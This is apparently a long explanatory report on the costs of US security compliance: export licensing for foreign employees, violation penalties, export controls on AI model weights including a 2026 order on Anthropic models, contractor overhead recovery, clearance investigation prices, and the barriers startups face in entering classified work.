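Applying to BIS is free. The State Department charges makers and exporters of military items $3,000 a year to register, or $4,000 if they received up to five export approvals in the past year. Each approval beyond five adds $1,100. A firm that got approvals for 100 foreign employees could owe about $108,500 at its next renewal, although the department caps the fee for some low-value exports.

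BIS has officially estimated the paperwork for an application at about half an hour, and the State Department at an hour. That may be enough time to fill in the form, but it isn't enough to classify a product, gather an employee's history and write a control plan.

Waiting for a license costs far more. BIS took an average of 62 days to process a license application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, even though it handled nearly 20 percent fewer applications, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026). *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), an alert from the law firm Miller & Chevalier, attributes the slowdown partly to staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

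Exporters describe much longer waits. In a survey for CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56 percent of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and 33 percent reported more than 300. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, so about ten reported the longest waits, and companies with stuck applications had the most reason to respond. But an average of processed applications can understate waits during a backlog, because it leaves out the cases still pending.

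Neither number separates deemed exports from shipments of goods, and CSIS couldn't separate exports to China from exports to allies. A company might reasonably plan for two or three months when hiring someone from a friendly country, and six or more when hiring someone from a country the government distrusts.

By law, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must decide a license application or refer it to the President within 90 days, according to its *Procedures for processing license applications*. Some steps, such as checks on the recipient abroad, don't count toward the 90 days. In April 2026 Representatives Meeks and Issa introduced a bill to make BIS decide within 90 days and have the Government Accountability Office audit the process, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats. The bill largely repeats the existing deadline, which suggests that BIS has been missing it.

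If an engineer costs $575 a day, the figure used earlier, and half the engineer's time is still useful during the wait, a 62-day wait costs about $18,000 and a 180-day wait costs about $52,000.

An application can also fail. BIS approved 85 percent of nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal year 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). The other 15 percent includes applications that BIS returned without a decision. ITAR is stricter about some nationalities. The State Department's policy is to refuse approvals for China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, so an employer is unlikely to get approval to give a Chinese citizen access to missile data.

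### What violations have cost

In 2025 the maximum civil penalty per violation was about $1.27 million under ITAR and about $374,000 under the EAR, or twice the value of the transaction if that was higher. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

In August 2024 the aerospace company RTX agreed to pay the State Department $200 million over 750 alleged ITAR violations. Many began with a wrong classification, and others involved employees taking laptops with technical data to prohibited countries. In February 2024 Boeing had agreed to pay $51 million over 199 alleged violations, including downloads of technical data by employees in China. The department let each company spend part of its penalty on improving compliance.

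The two settlements average about $267,000 and $256,000 per violation. These averages are not fixed rates, because the department chooses how many violations to charge and gives credit for voluntary disclosure. Both cases also cover many kinds of conduct besides releases to foreign staff.

Violations of the EAR have also led to large penalties. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Penalties in cases about a single foreign employee have been much smaller. Intevac, a California manufacturer, paid $115,000 in 2014 for releasing technology to a Russian engineer. A small firm with one careless release is more likely to face a penalty like Intevac's than one like RTX's, unless it hid the mistake.

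### Whom an employer may turn away

An employer can't avoid these requirements by hiring only citizens. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from rejecting citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and recent permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires the restriction, as with jobs that need a clearance. Export rules treat everyone in these groups as a US person, so an employer has no export-control reason to exclude them.

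The law gives much less protection to someone on a temporary visa. A company can generally decline to hire an H-1B worker because of their immigration status. But a company that accepted French visa holders and rejected Chinese ones would risk a national-origin discrimination claim, even if export licenses for Chinese engineers take longer.

Two Justice Department cases show how employers get this wrong:

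- **General Motors** paid $365,000 in a 2023 settlement. The department found that the company had required newly hired permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport. GM had mixed its export check with the separate check of whether a new employee may work in the United States.
- **SpaceX** faced a suit in August 2023 that accused it of discouraging refugees and people granted asylum from applying, and of refusing to hire them, between 2018 and 2022. The company had cited export law. The department dropped the case in February 2025, so no court settled the facts.

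The GM penalty is far smaller than RTX's $200 million, so a cautious export lawyer has an incentive to exclude too many people. It is safer for the company to first decide which jobs involve controlled technology. It can then ask everyone hired for those jobs whether they are US persons, and keep the answers separate from the work-eligibility check.

### A firm where one in five needs a license

A hypothetical engineering firm with 500 employees has just taken on a project involving technology controlled under the EAR. One hundred of its engineers are foreign persons who need licenses. In later years, the firm renews 25 licenses and gets new ones for 15 recruits. It files renewals early enough that nobody waits.

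| Cost | Assumption | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20 hours each at $100 | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| Waiting | 62 days, half the time useful | $1.78 million | $267,000 |
| Compliance staff | 2 people at $198,000 | $396,000 | $396,000 |
| Separate file storage and access controls | $300,000 to set up, then $600 per employee a year | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| Training and audits | Guess | $50,000 | $50,000 |
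| **Total** | | **$3.03 million** | **$1.09 million** |

The first year costs about $30,000 per licensed engineer, and later years about $11,000. If reviews took 180 days, the first-year total would rise to $6.4 million. By comparison, the paperwork for 100 licenses would cost $5,000 at BIS's estimate of half an hour per application.

The estimate depends most on the assumption that all 100 engineers need the controlled files. If the firm confined the files to a project team with only 30 of those engineers, it would save about $1.4 million in the first year. As with CMMC, a company often saves most by giving fewer people access. That works only if the controlled design can be separated from the company's other work, which may be feasible for a camera sensor but much less so for a product that everyone works on together.

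### Export controls on AI model weights

As of early December 2026, no published export rule lists AI model weights as a controlled technology. The government has twice come close to controlling them, and it treated foreign staff differently each time.

| Date | Government action | Foreign employees of a US developer |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | BIS lists the weights of the most advanced closed models | Exempt |
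| May 2025 | BIS says it won't enforce the rule | No license needed |
| June 12, 2026 | Commerce restricts two Anthropic models | License needed, including for Anthropic's own staff |
| June 26, 2026 | Commerce loosens the order | Anthropic's staff exempt for one model |
| June 30, 2026 | Commerce lifts the order | No license needed |
| November 19, 2026 | BIS formally removes weights from its list | No license needed |

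The first attempt was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI diffusion rule. It covered the weights of closed models, whose developers don't publish them, if training took at least 10^26 computing operations. That was roughly double the number used to train the most advanced models at the time, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). A closed model was exempt if it was weaker than the best model with published weights, so the threshold for control would have risen as open models improved.

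A developer would have needed a license to send covered weights anywhere in the world. BIS planned to refuse most applications, but made an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries if they stored the weights securely.

The rule didn't require licenses for deemed exports to employees of companies based in those countries. Perkins Coie describes the exemption as covering "permanent regular employees", which would leave some contractors outside it. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a US developer could therefore have worked with the weights in California without a license, but copying them to a server in China would have required one. The rule would have done little to limit which employees could access the weights.

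The listing also left out most training know-how, because it covered only a model's weights, the values it learns in training. BIS argued that architectures and supporting code were often public or easier to reverse-engineer, and that even with them, a rival without thousands of advanced chips couldn't train its own weights. A company with a secret method for training models more cheaply might consider that method more worth stealing than its weights.

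The diffusion rule's legal status was unclear for 18 months after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the announcement was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned that the diffusion rule was still in effect and that the government has five years to pursue violations. BIS ended the confusion by issuing *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which removed the listing for model weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026) and focused on chips and data centers instead.

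Model weights that aren't on an export control list can still fall under general restrictions, such as those on embargoed countries and foreign military intelligence. But a developer generally needs no license to share unlisted technology with foreign staff in the United States. A developer that also designs chips or does military work has to classify the chip or military technology separately.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

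Commerce can restrict a particular company without a listing by sending an "is informed" letter. The letter imposes a license requirement immediately and without public comment, as the legal publication Lawfare explains.

Anthropic received an export-control directive on June 12, 2026. It required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, could access the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government feared that users could bypass the safeguards and use the models for hacking. Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying other public models could find the same flaws.

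Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had too many users to identify and block only the foreign persons at short notice. Checking the nationality of its own staff would have been easier. Anthropic described the order as covering all foreign nationals, but the EAR's definition of "foreign person" excludes permanent residents and refugees, so the order probably didn't affect some of its immigrant staff.

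On June 26, Commerce dropped the license requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later, it ended the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Foreign staff had no access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for 18 days.

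The order's legality is doubtful. For ordinary users, the dispute is about whether typing a question into a model "releases" its technology. BIS had held since 2009 that remote use of software is not an export if the user can't download the code. Its November rule narrows that position for computing power in foreign data centers but doesn't abandon it, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Commerce will probably reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of the answers. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the order in June.

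The government's case is stronger for employees who handle the weights directly. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, giving them that access probably is a release of technology. A possible counterargument is that weights resemble "object code", the form of a program that a computer runs, which the EAR exempts from the deemed-export rule. The two are similar in that people can't read them but a machine can use them. If a court accepted the comparison, BIS would have to change its regulations before it could require licenses for foreign staff.

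A developer also can't be sure that the risk of license requirements has passed. "Is informed" letters are confidential, and outsiders saw Anthropic's only because Bloomberg published it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to revisit the license requirements in the June 26 letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary listing with technical thresholds, so that every developer would at least know what is controlled.

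The cost of such a listing would depend heavily on whether it exempted employees. The diffusion rule exempted them from the start, and the June order did so after two weeks. Without an exemption, a developer would have to go through the six steps above for every foreign researcher who works with the weights. It would also have to keep those researchers away from its main product for two months or more while BIS reviewed the applications.

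## Who pays: overhead rates and government-funded vetting

Defense contractors recover much of what they spend on security by charging it to the government, either by billing for the costs or by including them in a fixed price. The government also pays directly for most background investigations. How much a company recovers depends on what kind of contracts it has, and a company with no government contracts recovers nothing.

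### Which costs the government accepts

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government repays the contractor's costs and usually adds a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, the two sides agree on a price in advance, and the contractor keeps any savings and absorbs any overrun.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the government's main purchasing rulebook. Under FAR's *Subpart 31.2* (2026), a cost is allowable, meaning that a contractor may charge it to the government, only if it:

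- is reasonable;
- is allocable to the contract;
- follows the accounting standards that apply to the company;
- fits the terms of the contract;
- stays within the regulation's limits on particular items, which rule out bad debts and most advertising.

A cost is reasonable if a prudent person in a competitive business would have paid it. If an official challenges the amount, the contractor has to prove it was reasonable. Allocability is the accounting question of which contracts should bear the cost. A contract can bear a cost incurred only for it, a fair share of a cost that also benefits other work, or a share of something the whole business needs.

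Most security spending should pass these tests. FAR 31.205-29, *Plant protection costs*, specifically allows guards' wages, uniforms and equipment, depreciation on protective assets, and "necessary expenses to comply with military requirements."

Disputes are more likely over the amount. Suppose a company spends $394,000 a year on a guard post so that it can leave papers out overnight in its SCIF. An auditor might ask whether a prudent business would have bought safes instead. If the guards also protect a commercial factory next door, the company can charge its defense contracts for only part of their wages.

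### How an overhead rate works

A direct cost, such as an engineer's pay for hours spent on a contract, belongs to that contract alone. An indirect cost, such as the FSO's salary, is shared by several contracts. To calculate its overhead rate, a company collects its indirect costs in a pool and divides the total by a base, often its direct labor cost.

A hypothetical firm spends $50 million a year on direct labor and $2 million on security. Cost-reimbursement contracts account for 60 percent of the labor. Security raises the firm's overhead rate by 4 percentage points ($2 million divided by $50 million), so the firm adds $4 for security to every $100 of direct labor on a contract.

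| Type of contract | Direct labor | Share of security cost | How the firm recovers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-reimbursement | $30 million | $1.2 million | The government repays it |
| Fixed-price | $20 million | $0.8 million | The firm must win work at prices that cover it |
| **Total** | **$50 million** | **$2 million** | |

The $0.8 million is at risk because a competitor with lower security costs can bid less. The firm also can't raise a fixed price after signing. If its security spending rose to $3 million, the firm would recover $600,000 of the increase through its cost-reimbursement contracts and absorb the other $400,000 until it could bid for new work.

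Without government contracts, the same firm would have to take the whole $2 million out of profit or charge its commercial customers more. An AI developer that sells only to businesses and consumers is in this position, however closely it follows the defense rules.

How a company groups its costs also affects who pays. If only half of the firm's labor is on classified work, it could put classified security in a separate pool and charge it only to classified contracts. The rate would be 8 points on classified work and zero on everything else, which would help the firm compete for commercial business. Under FAR, each contract's share must reflect the benefit it gets, and staff at other sites may need a separate pool. Engineers who work at a military base, for example, get little benefit from guards at the contractor's headquarters.

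The rules also bar a firm from charging twice. If it already charges the guards at most of its buildings to the overhead pool, it can't bill one customer separately for a guard who does the same job in similar circumstances.

### What the new rules change

In 2025 the government began rewriting the whole FAR. DoD's *Class Deviation*, a memo telling contracting officers to depart from the codified text, put the rewritten cost rules into effect at the Pentagon on February 1, 2026. A line-by-line comparison by Crowell & Moring shows that the new rules keep the five tests. They replace "prudent person" with "reasonable person," and contractors must still justify any cost an official challenges.

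The test for allocability may have changed slightly more. The old text required contracts to bear costs according to the benefits they received or some other fair relationship. It listed three kinds of cost that qualified, all subject to that principle. The new text lists the principle as one of four alternatives, so a contractor could argue that a cost now qualifies if the business needs it, even if the contract gets little benefit. Officials may reply that the drafters were only tidying the wording.

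The codified text won't change until the government finishes a formal rulemaking. It published proposals in June and September 2026, and the last set was due by the end of the year, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026).

An executive order of April 30, 2026 makes fixed-price contracts the default, which could affect contractors more than any of these edits. Officials who want another type must justify it in writing and, above certain amounts, get the agency head's approval. FedScoop gives thresholds of $35 million for NASA and $25 million for the Department of Homeland Security. If the firm in the example had 40 percent of its labor on cost-reimbursement contracts instead of 60 percent, the government would repay $0.8 million and the firm would have to recover $1.2 million through its prices.

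The effect on classified work may be smaller than that. Fuentes, Roth and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, note that the order allows other contract types for research and for developing major systems before production, and many classified programs are at that stage. The administration's main example of waste was about $120 billion of cost-reimbursement consulting contracts in fiscal year 2024, according to Jenner & Block's *The Fix Is In*.

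The preference may not last either. Congress gave the Pentagon a nearly identical mandate in the fiscal year 2017 defense authorization act, and the Pentagon reversed course in 2022, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026).

### Why rooms and computers take longer

A company can put an FSO's salary into the overhead pool in the year it pays the salary. A new SCIF or server room is a capital asset, so the company depreciates it, spreading the cost over the years it expects to use the room.

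The small SCIF priced earlier adds $800,000 to the cost of ordinary office space, or $80,000 a year in depreciation over ten years. In the first year, the firm in the example would recover $48,000 of that depreciation from its cost-reimbursement contracts and up to $32,000 through fixed prices. It could recover the other $720,000 only in later years.

The government doesn't reimburse interest on a loan for the room. Contractors can claim a separate allowance, called "cost of money," for the capital they have tied up in buildings and equipment, but it may be less than the interest the bank charges.

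If the classified work ends after four years, $480,000 of the cost still hasn't entered the overhead pool. The firm can keep charging depreciation if other contracts use the room. If none do, officials may object to paying for an empty SCIF. The FAR suggests that companies and contracting officers agree in writing on how to treat certain costs, including idle facilities and costs incurred before the contract begins, preferably before the company spends the money.

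Renting ties up less of a company's cash than owning, because monthly payments for a shared SCIF or a classified cloud service can usually go into the overhead pool as the company makes them. Renting might therefore make sense for a small firm even if owning would be cheaper over ten years.

A contract can also pay for a room directly. If an agency wants a special room for one program and no other work will use it, the contractor may be able to charge the construction to that contract as it spends the money. A fixed-price contract can cover the room by listing it as a separate item. The government may then own some of what it paid for, and the contractor might need permission to use it for another customer.

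Contractors with large negotiated contracts must also follow the federal Cost Accounting Standards. Since June 30, 2026, some of the standards apply to a contractor that receives $35 million of covered contracts in an accounting period, and all of them apply at $100 million, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

In July the Cost Accounting Standards Board removed most of its standards on capital assets and depreciation because it found that commercial accounting rules were comparable (Smith, 2026, *CAS Board Finalizes Rule Aligning 4 Cost Accounting Standards With GAAP*). The board hopes to make defense work easier for companies that are new to it. But it doesn't expect contractors to change how they depreciate assets, so the firm in the example would probably still wait ten years for its $800,000.

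### Who pays for background investigations

Federal agencies pay for clearance investigations out of their own budgets, and the government doesn't bill employers for their staff's clearances. Agencies order the investigations from DCSA under interagency agreements, and their payments go into a revolving account, the Working Capital Fund, according to DCSA (2021). For Pentagon cases, DCSA charges for the investigation when it schedules the case and for the clearance decision after the investigation closes.

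The table shows prices from October 1, 2026, published by DCSA (2025). Pentagon prices include adjudication, which other agencies do themselves.

| Service | Typical use | Pentagon price | Price for other agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Low-risk jobs without classified access | $338 | $197 |
| Tier 2 | Moderate-risk jobs without classified access | $735 | $455 |
| Tier 3 | Confidential or Secret clearance | $735 | $455 |
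| Tier 4 | High-risk jobs without classified access | $4,810 | $4,460 |
| Tier 5 | Top Secret clearance or SCI | $6,240 | $5,890 |
| Continuous vetting, per year | Monitoring people with national security access | $94.80 | $83.40 |

A Top Secret case costs more than eight times as much as a Secret one, largely because of the interviews. If a Secret case turns up something that requires a detailed interview with the applicant, DCSA charges another $1,056. Covering time spent abroad adds $990.

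DCSA may have charged less than its full costs in the past. It held or cut its prices for six years to run down its cash reserves, then raised investigation prices by 10 percent in fiscal year 2026, according to NIH's *For Administrators*. DCSA expected another 10 percent increase for 2027 but left prices unchanged, which it credited to process improvements.

The employer still pays for the FSO's time, fingerprinting, training and the wait, which is by far the largest cost. For a Secret clearance, the Pentagon pays $735, while the employer of the half-idle engineer in the earlier example loses $57,000.

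A contractor can usually charge the idle time to overhead, where the government may repay part of it. If ten engineers at the $50 million firm waited half-idle for Secret clearances, the $570,000 cost would add about 1.1 points to the overhead rate.

### How big is the subsidy?

DCSA's price notice doesn't separate contractors' cases from those of government employees, so the size of the subsidy has to be an estimate. The one below assumes that:

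- all 984,000 monitored contractor employees cost the Pentagon price for continuous vetting;
- 55 percent of new clearances are Secret and 45 percent are Top Secret, based on the Pentagon's 2020 count of 543,462 contractor employees with Secret clearances;
- nobody needs extra interviews or a full reinvestigation.

The number of new cases each year is a guess, so the table shows three possibilities.

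| New clearances each year, as a share of cleared staff | Investigations and decisions | Continuous vetting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $158 million | $93 million | $251 million |
| 10% | $316 million | $93 million | $409 million |
| 15% | $474 million | $93 million | $567 million |

The middle estimate is about $416 a year per cleared employee and about a third of what DCSA spends on background investigations, which seems plausible for contractors' share. Top Secret cases make up most of the cost, so the estimate would fall considerably if fewer new hires needed Top Secret clearances. With 10 percent new cases and 30 percent of those Top Secret, the total would be about $328 million.

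Companies also don't pay DCSA to clear and inspect them. DCSA spent $163 million on its industrial security mission in fiscal year 2025, and including that brings the middle estimate to about $570 million.

Government-funded vetting saves an established contractor less than these totals, because if DCSA billed it for vetting, the contractor would add the cost to overhead and charge much of it back to the government. The firm in the example would get 60 percent back automatically. A new company with one small fixed-price contract benefits much more, because it would struggle to recover $6,240 for each engineer who needs a Top Secret clearance.

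### The argument over CMMC costs

Unlike vetting, which the government funds, CMMC certification requires companies to pay the assessors themselves. When the Pentagon was writing the CMMC rule, industry commenters asked it to state that contractors could recover the cost of reassessment and recertification. CSIS reports that the Pentagon declined.

A contractor can still argue that the costs are allowable under the ordinary tests, particularly if a contract requires certification. CSIS concludes that companies with cost-reimbursement contracts may be able to charge the government, while companies with fixed-price contracts have to include the expense in future bids. But without a clear statement from the Pentagon, a contractor can't be sure a charge is allowable until an official accepts it. The cost of a second assessment after a failed first one might be especially hard to defend.

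The July 2026 suspension also raises the question of whether the government should help pay for a certificate it no longer requires. An article on LexBlog explains that officials judge whether a cost was reasonable by the circumstances when the contractor incurred it. A company that paid an assessor in May, with the November deadline approaching, therefore has a good argument for recovering the cost. The argument is weaker for a company that pays now, unless a prime contractor insists on certification.

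A clear rule would help small firms most. Certification costs a small company an estimated $35,000 a year. A machine shop that sells parts at fixed prices has to build that into each bid and hope its competitors do the same. CSIS suggests that the Pentagon set clearer standards for which CMMC costs it will reimburse. That would help companies with cost-reimbursement work, but the machine shop would still have to win contracts at prices high enough to cover certification.

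### What reimbursement encourages

Reimbursement makes companies much more willing to comply. If the $50 million firm spends another $100,000 on security, it will recover $60,000 through its cost-reimbursement contracts. A company that expected to pay the full amount itself would be more tempted to delay the work or interpret the rule narrowly.

When the government pays 60 percent of the cost, the contractor also has less reason to fight an unnecessary requirement or look for a cheaper way to meet it. Officials often negotiate the fee on a cost-reimbursement contract as a share of expected costs, so higher security spending can slightly raise the fee on the next contract. Competition limits this, because a high overhead rate makes it harder to win bids. Fixed-price contracts give the contractor a stronger reason to save money, but some of the savings might come from weaker security.

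The system favors companies that already have a lot of defense work. If the $50 million firm won a contract with another $10 million of labor and its security costs stayed the same, security would fall from 4 points of overhead to about 3.3. A smaller rival with $10 million of labor and $800,000 of security costs would have to add 8 points of overhead to its bids.

Reimbursement also makes security costs hard to see. The government pays for the guards, the FSO and the SCIF as part of the price of a missile or a software contract, with no separate charge on the invoice. On a competitive fixed-price contract, officials may never look at the contractor's costs. Subcontracts make security costs even harder to see. If a supplier raises its price by $35,000 to pay for certification, and the prime contractor adds 10 percent for overhead, then an 8 percent fee, the government pays about $41,600.

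The Pentagon could make these costs easier to see by requiring contractors to report security spending separately from other indirect costs. Its cost rules already require this for contractors' own research and for preparing bids, but not for security. The change would mean more bookkeeping, and the Pentagon would have to define what counts as security. But even a rough figure from company accounts would be better than the guesses in the old industry survey.

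## What a startup pays to enter classified work

A company new to classified work has no classified contracts over which to spread its security costs. For example, a military program office might see an unclassified demonstration by a venture-funded software company with 40 employees and a commercial product, and want the software for a Secret project. The company would then face many months of preparation before the government owed it anything, and it could fail at several points.

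### The circular problem

A startup may need a facility clearance (FCL) to read the classified requirement it wants to bid on. To get the clearance, it needs a sponsor and usually a DD Form 254, which seldom arrives before the contract award. One contractor told MITRE, "Can't bid without FCL; can't get FCL without award." The startup also needs an accredited room and a classified network to do the work, and those require a sponsor too.

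Agencies may sponsor a company that is still competing, but six of MITRE's interviewees said contracting offices don't know how to sponsor anyone or don't want to. Some officials are too busy or have no training, and others would rather leave the job to a prime contractor. Nine interviewees blamed late DD 254s on officials who don't know how to fill in the form. One company wrote the form for its customer and still went through four to six drafts over weeks or months.

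A cleared prime contractor can sponsor the startup instead, which is often quicker because primes know the process and can coach a newcomer. However, a prime has good reason to choose a subcontractor that already has a clearance. Smaller companies also told MITRE that subcontracting cuts their profit margin and can expose their proprietary technology to the prime. An earlier start may justify the lower margin, but showing code to a possible competitor is harder to accept.

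A cleared company that can't store classified papers has to visit a reading room to see a contract's classified requirements. The reading rooms open to contractors are at places such as Fort Meade in Maryland and Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, so a startup in San Francisco might fly its engineers across the country to read about a contract it will probably lose. The company then needs an approved place to write the classified parts of its proposal.

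The Pentagon has a program for classified conversations with experts whose employers have no clearance, but none of the companies that MITRE interviewed had heard of it. The program only goes up to Secret and excludes companies that have already applied for a facility clearance. MITRE wants to extend it to Top Secret and let a few people from each company use it to answer classified solicitations. That seems more useful than processing clearances faster, because a startup could compete first and apply for its clearance after the government had picked it.

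### Investors and the filing system

Once it has a sponsor, the startup has to explain who owns it, but its venture capital funds may be unwilling to name their own backers. Companies told MITRE that they commonly ask the investors to speak to DCSA directly, which delays the filing further. One interviewee complained that many DCSA representatives lack the training to assess venture funding. If a company's second submission is still deficient, it goes to the back of the line.

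DCSA's instructions for applicants don't help much. The handbook dates from 2018, and by 2023 the agency's guidance was spread over four websites and 18 guides, according to MITRE. Industry representatives spent two days with DCSA in January 2025 working on better instructions, which had not appeared when MITRE finished its study. One contractor said DCSA had rejected sponsorship packages because the required facts were in the statement of work and not in the document the reviewer expected. Another said that resubmitting meant entering everything into the online system again. DCSA is building a replacement for that system, but officials did not expect it until mid- to late 2027.

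The program office can do little to shorten the wait, because DCSA controls the queue. MITRE wants DCSA to appoint liaisons who would learn which cases matter most to the military. That might speed up an urgent project, but a startup without an influential customer could wait even longer.

### Nineteen months to the first payment

The timeline below assumes that the program office keeps the contract open, that DCSA requires no measures to mitigate foreign ownership, and that the startup shares a room that already has a Secret network.

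| Month | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The program office drafts the DD 254 and sponsors the company, which gathers information from its investors | Assumption |
| 5 | The company files its documents and its managers' clearance requests | DCSA's 20- and 45-day deadlines |
| 6–14 | DCSA reviews the company's ownership | 40-week average |
| 8–14 | Five engineers wait for Secret clearances | 197-day average |
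| 15–17 | The company waits for approval to share a room | 10-week average |
| 18 | Classified work begins | |
| 19 | The government pays the first invoice | Assumption |

A company with simple ownership could be faster. If DCSA finished its review in three months, the schedule would depend on the engineers' clearances, and the first payment might arrive in month 14.

The company could also wait far longer. Contractors told MITRE that getting their own connection to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret network, often takes two years, and one called a year the best case. If the startup applied for a connection in month 15 and waited two years, its first payment would come in month 40. By then the contract might be over, which interviewees said is common.

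### The bill

The next table shows the startup's total spending before that first payment. The second column is for a company that needs SCI access and builds its own small SCIF. Building the SCIF takes 18 months after the company gets its clearance, which delays the first payment to month 34.

| Cost before the first payment | Secret work in a shared room | SCI work in its own SCIF |
|---|---|---|
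| Five engineers, half-idle while they wait for clearances | $285,000 | $350,000 |
| Part-time facility security officer | $42,000 | $87,000 |
| Ownership form | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Outside lawyers, 40 hours | $28,000 | $28,000 |
| Protecting CUI | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Self-assessment under CMMC | $37,000 | $37,000 |
| Room | $12,000 | $860,000 |
| Half-time manager for classified computers, six months | none | $50,000 |
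| **Total** | **$513,000** | **$1.52 million** |

Most of the prices come from the earlier examples, and the lawyers' hours are a guess. The figure for protecting CUI comes from a real contractor with a yearly budget of $3 million. Schwartz (2026), in *Statement of Moshe Schwartz*, told a House committee that the contractor had spent $100,000 preparing for CMMC and was spending another $100,000 on the audit. The startup can skip the audit for now because of the July suspension. The totals leave out classified computers and network equipment.

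The startup spends all of this before it earns any classified revenue. In the cheaper case, it has spent about $489,000, or 95 percent of the total, by the end of month 14, when it learns whether it can have a clearance. If DCSA turns it down, only the CUI protections are likely to be of much use elsewhere.

Paying engineers while they wait for clearances is the largest cost in the first column and the easiest to reduce. If all five work full-time on the commercial product until their clearances arrive, the bill falls to $228,000. A startup is therefore better off nominating engineers it already employs than hiring people for the contract.

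For a company of this size, the delay is probably worse than the expense. At $210,000 per employee, it spends $8.4 million a year on staff, so $513,000 is about three weeks' payroll. But if it has raised enough money for two years, 18 months would pass before the first classified payment. A small contract may not even justify the expense. At a 10 percent profit margin, a $1 million-a-year contract would take about five years to repay $513,000, unless the company could recover some of it through overhead.

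### Are security rules driving suppliers away?

The number of small businesses with Pentagon contracts fell by 43 percent between fiscal years 2011 and 2020, according to GAO figures that Schwartz gave the committee. It fell another 5 percent in 2021 and 7 percent in 2022, according to a Bloomberg analysis. If the two counts are comparable, the number fell by about half in 11 years.

Security rules are unlikely to be the main reason the number of small suppliers fell by 43 percent. Over the same period, the Pentagon's spending with small businesses rose by about 15 percent, so the average small supplier received roughly twice as much, as one would expect if officials were combining purchases into fewer, larger contracts. Schwartz suggests that the number also fell because the Pentagon can meet its targets for spending with small businesses without recruiting new ones.

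Facility clearances can't explain a decline this large. Across the government, the number of small contractors fell from more than 100,000 in 2014 to about 67,000 in 2023. That loss of 33,000 is more than twice the number of cleared facilities today. The clearance program also dates from 1993, long before the decline began. The CUI rules cover many more companies, but defense contractors didn't have to follow them until the end of 2017. Schwartz reports a similar decline at civilian agencies, where the Pentagon's cybersecurity clause doesn't apply.

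Security rules could still be keeping new companies out, because the totals don't separate companies that left from companies that never entered. In a 2026 survey by NDIA, the defense industry association where Schwartz is a fellow, 32 percent of small businesses called delays in getting clearances or access to classified facilities a significant challenge. The survey also found that 56 percent of companies named paperwork and the buying process among the hardest parts of dealing with the government, and 33 percent named regulation.

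Thirty-two percent is high for a problem that affects only companies in or near classified work. But NDIA has an interest in lighter rules, and a company can find the delays difficult without leaving because of them. The survey also probably missed most companies that had already given up. The evidence that security requirements make classified work slow and expensive to enter is stronger than the evidence that they caused the general decline.

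### Getting a clearance before a contract

The most direct remedy is to sponsor promising companies before they have classified work. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage military technology, tried this in a pilot called BRIDGES, selecting 19 small businesses for clearances valid through September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Space Force Eyes DARPA Clearance Model*. The pilot also offered them access to secure facilities and quarterly meetings with Pentagon program offices, addressing all three parts of the circular problem.

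Nineteen companies are very few compared with the 12,500 cleared facilities. The success of clearing them depends on how many then found classified work, and with it another sponsor, before their clearances ran out.

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the military, plans something similar. Officials said in September that the unit would soon sponsor startups for temporary clearances so that they could join classified conversations before winning major contracts (DefenseScoop, 2026). If the plan works, the startup in the example could avoid much of the four-month search for a sponsor and learn what the military needs before spending heavily on a bid.

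### Software for the paperwork

DARPA has also paid for TurboFCL, software that guides a company through its application for a facility clearance in plain English, as tax software does for a tax return. DARPA's *TurboFCL SBIR Topic Industry Day* (2025), a presentation to possible developers, calls the clearance "a key barrier to entry" for small businesses. The agency is still looking for test users and is offering the tool free through December 2026, according to the program's web page, DARPA's *SBIR*.

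Since more than half of first submissions contain errors or gaps, better packages should save some time. But a DARPA spokesperson told ClearanceJobs that TurboFCL is "a preparatory tool only," and it doesn't connect to DCSA's systems. In the timeline above, it might shorten the preparation and prevent some corrections during the 40-week review. The company would still have to find a sponsor and get its venture investors to name their backers. MITRE recommends comparing the error rates and preparation times of TurboFCL packages with those of packages that companies prepare by hand, which would show whether the tool is worth adopting widely.

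### Renting rooms, staff and computing

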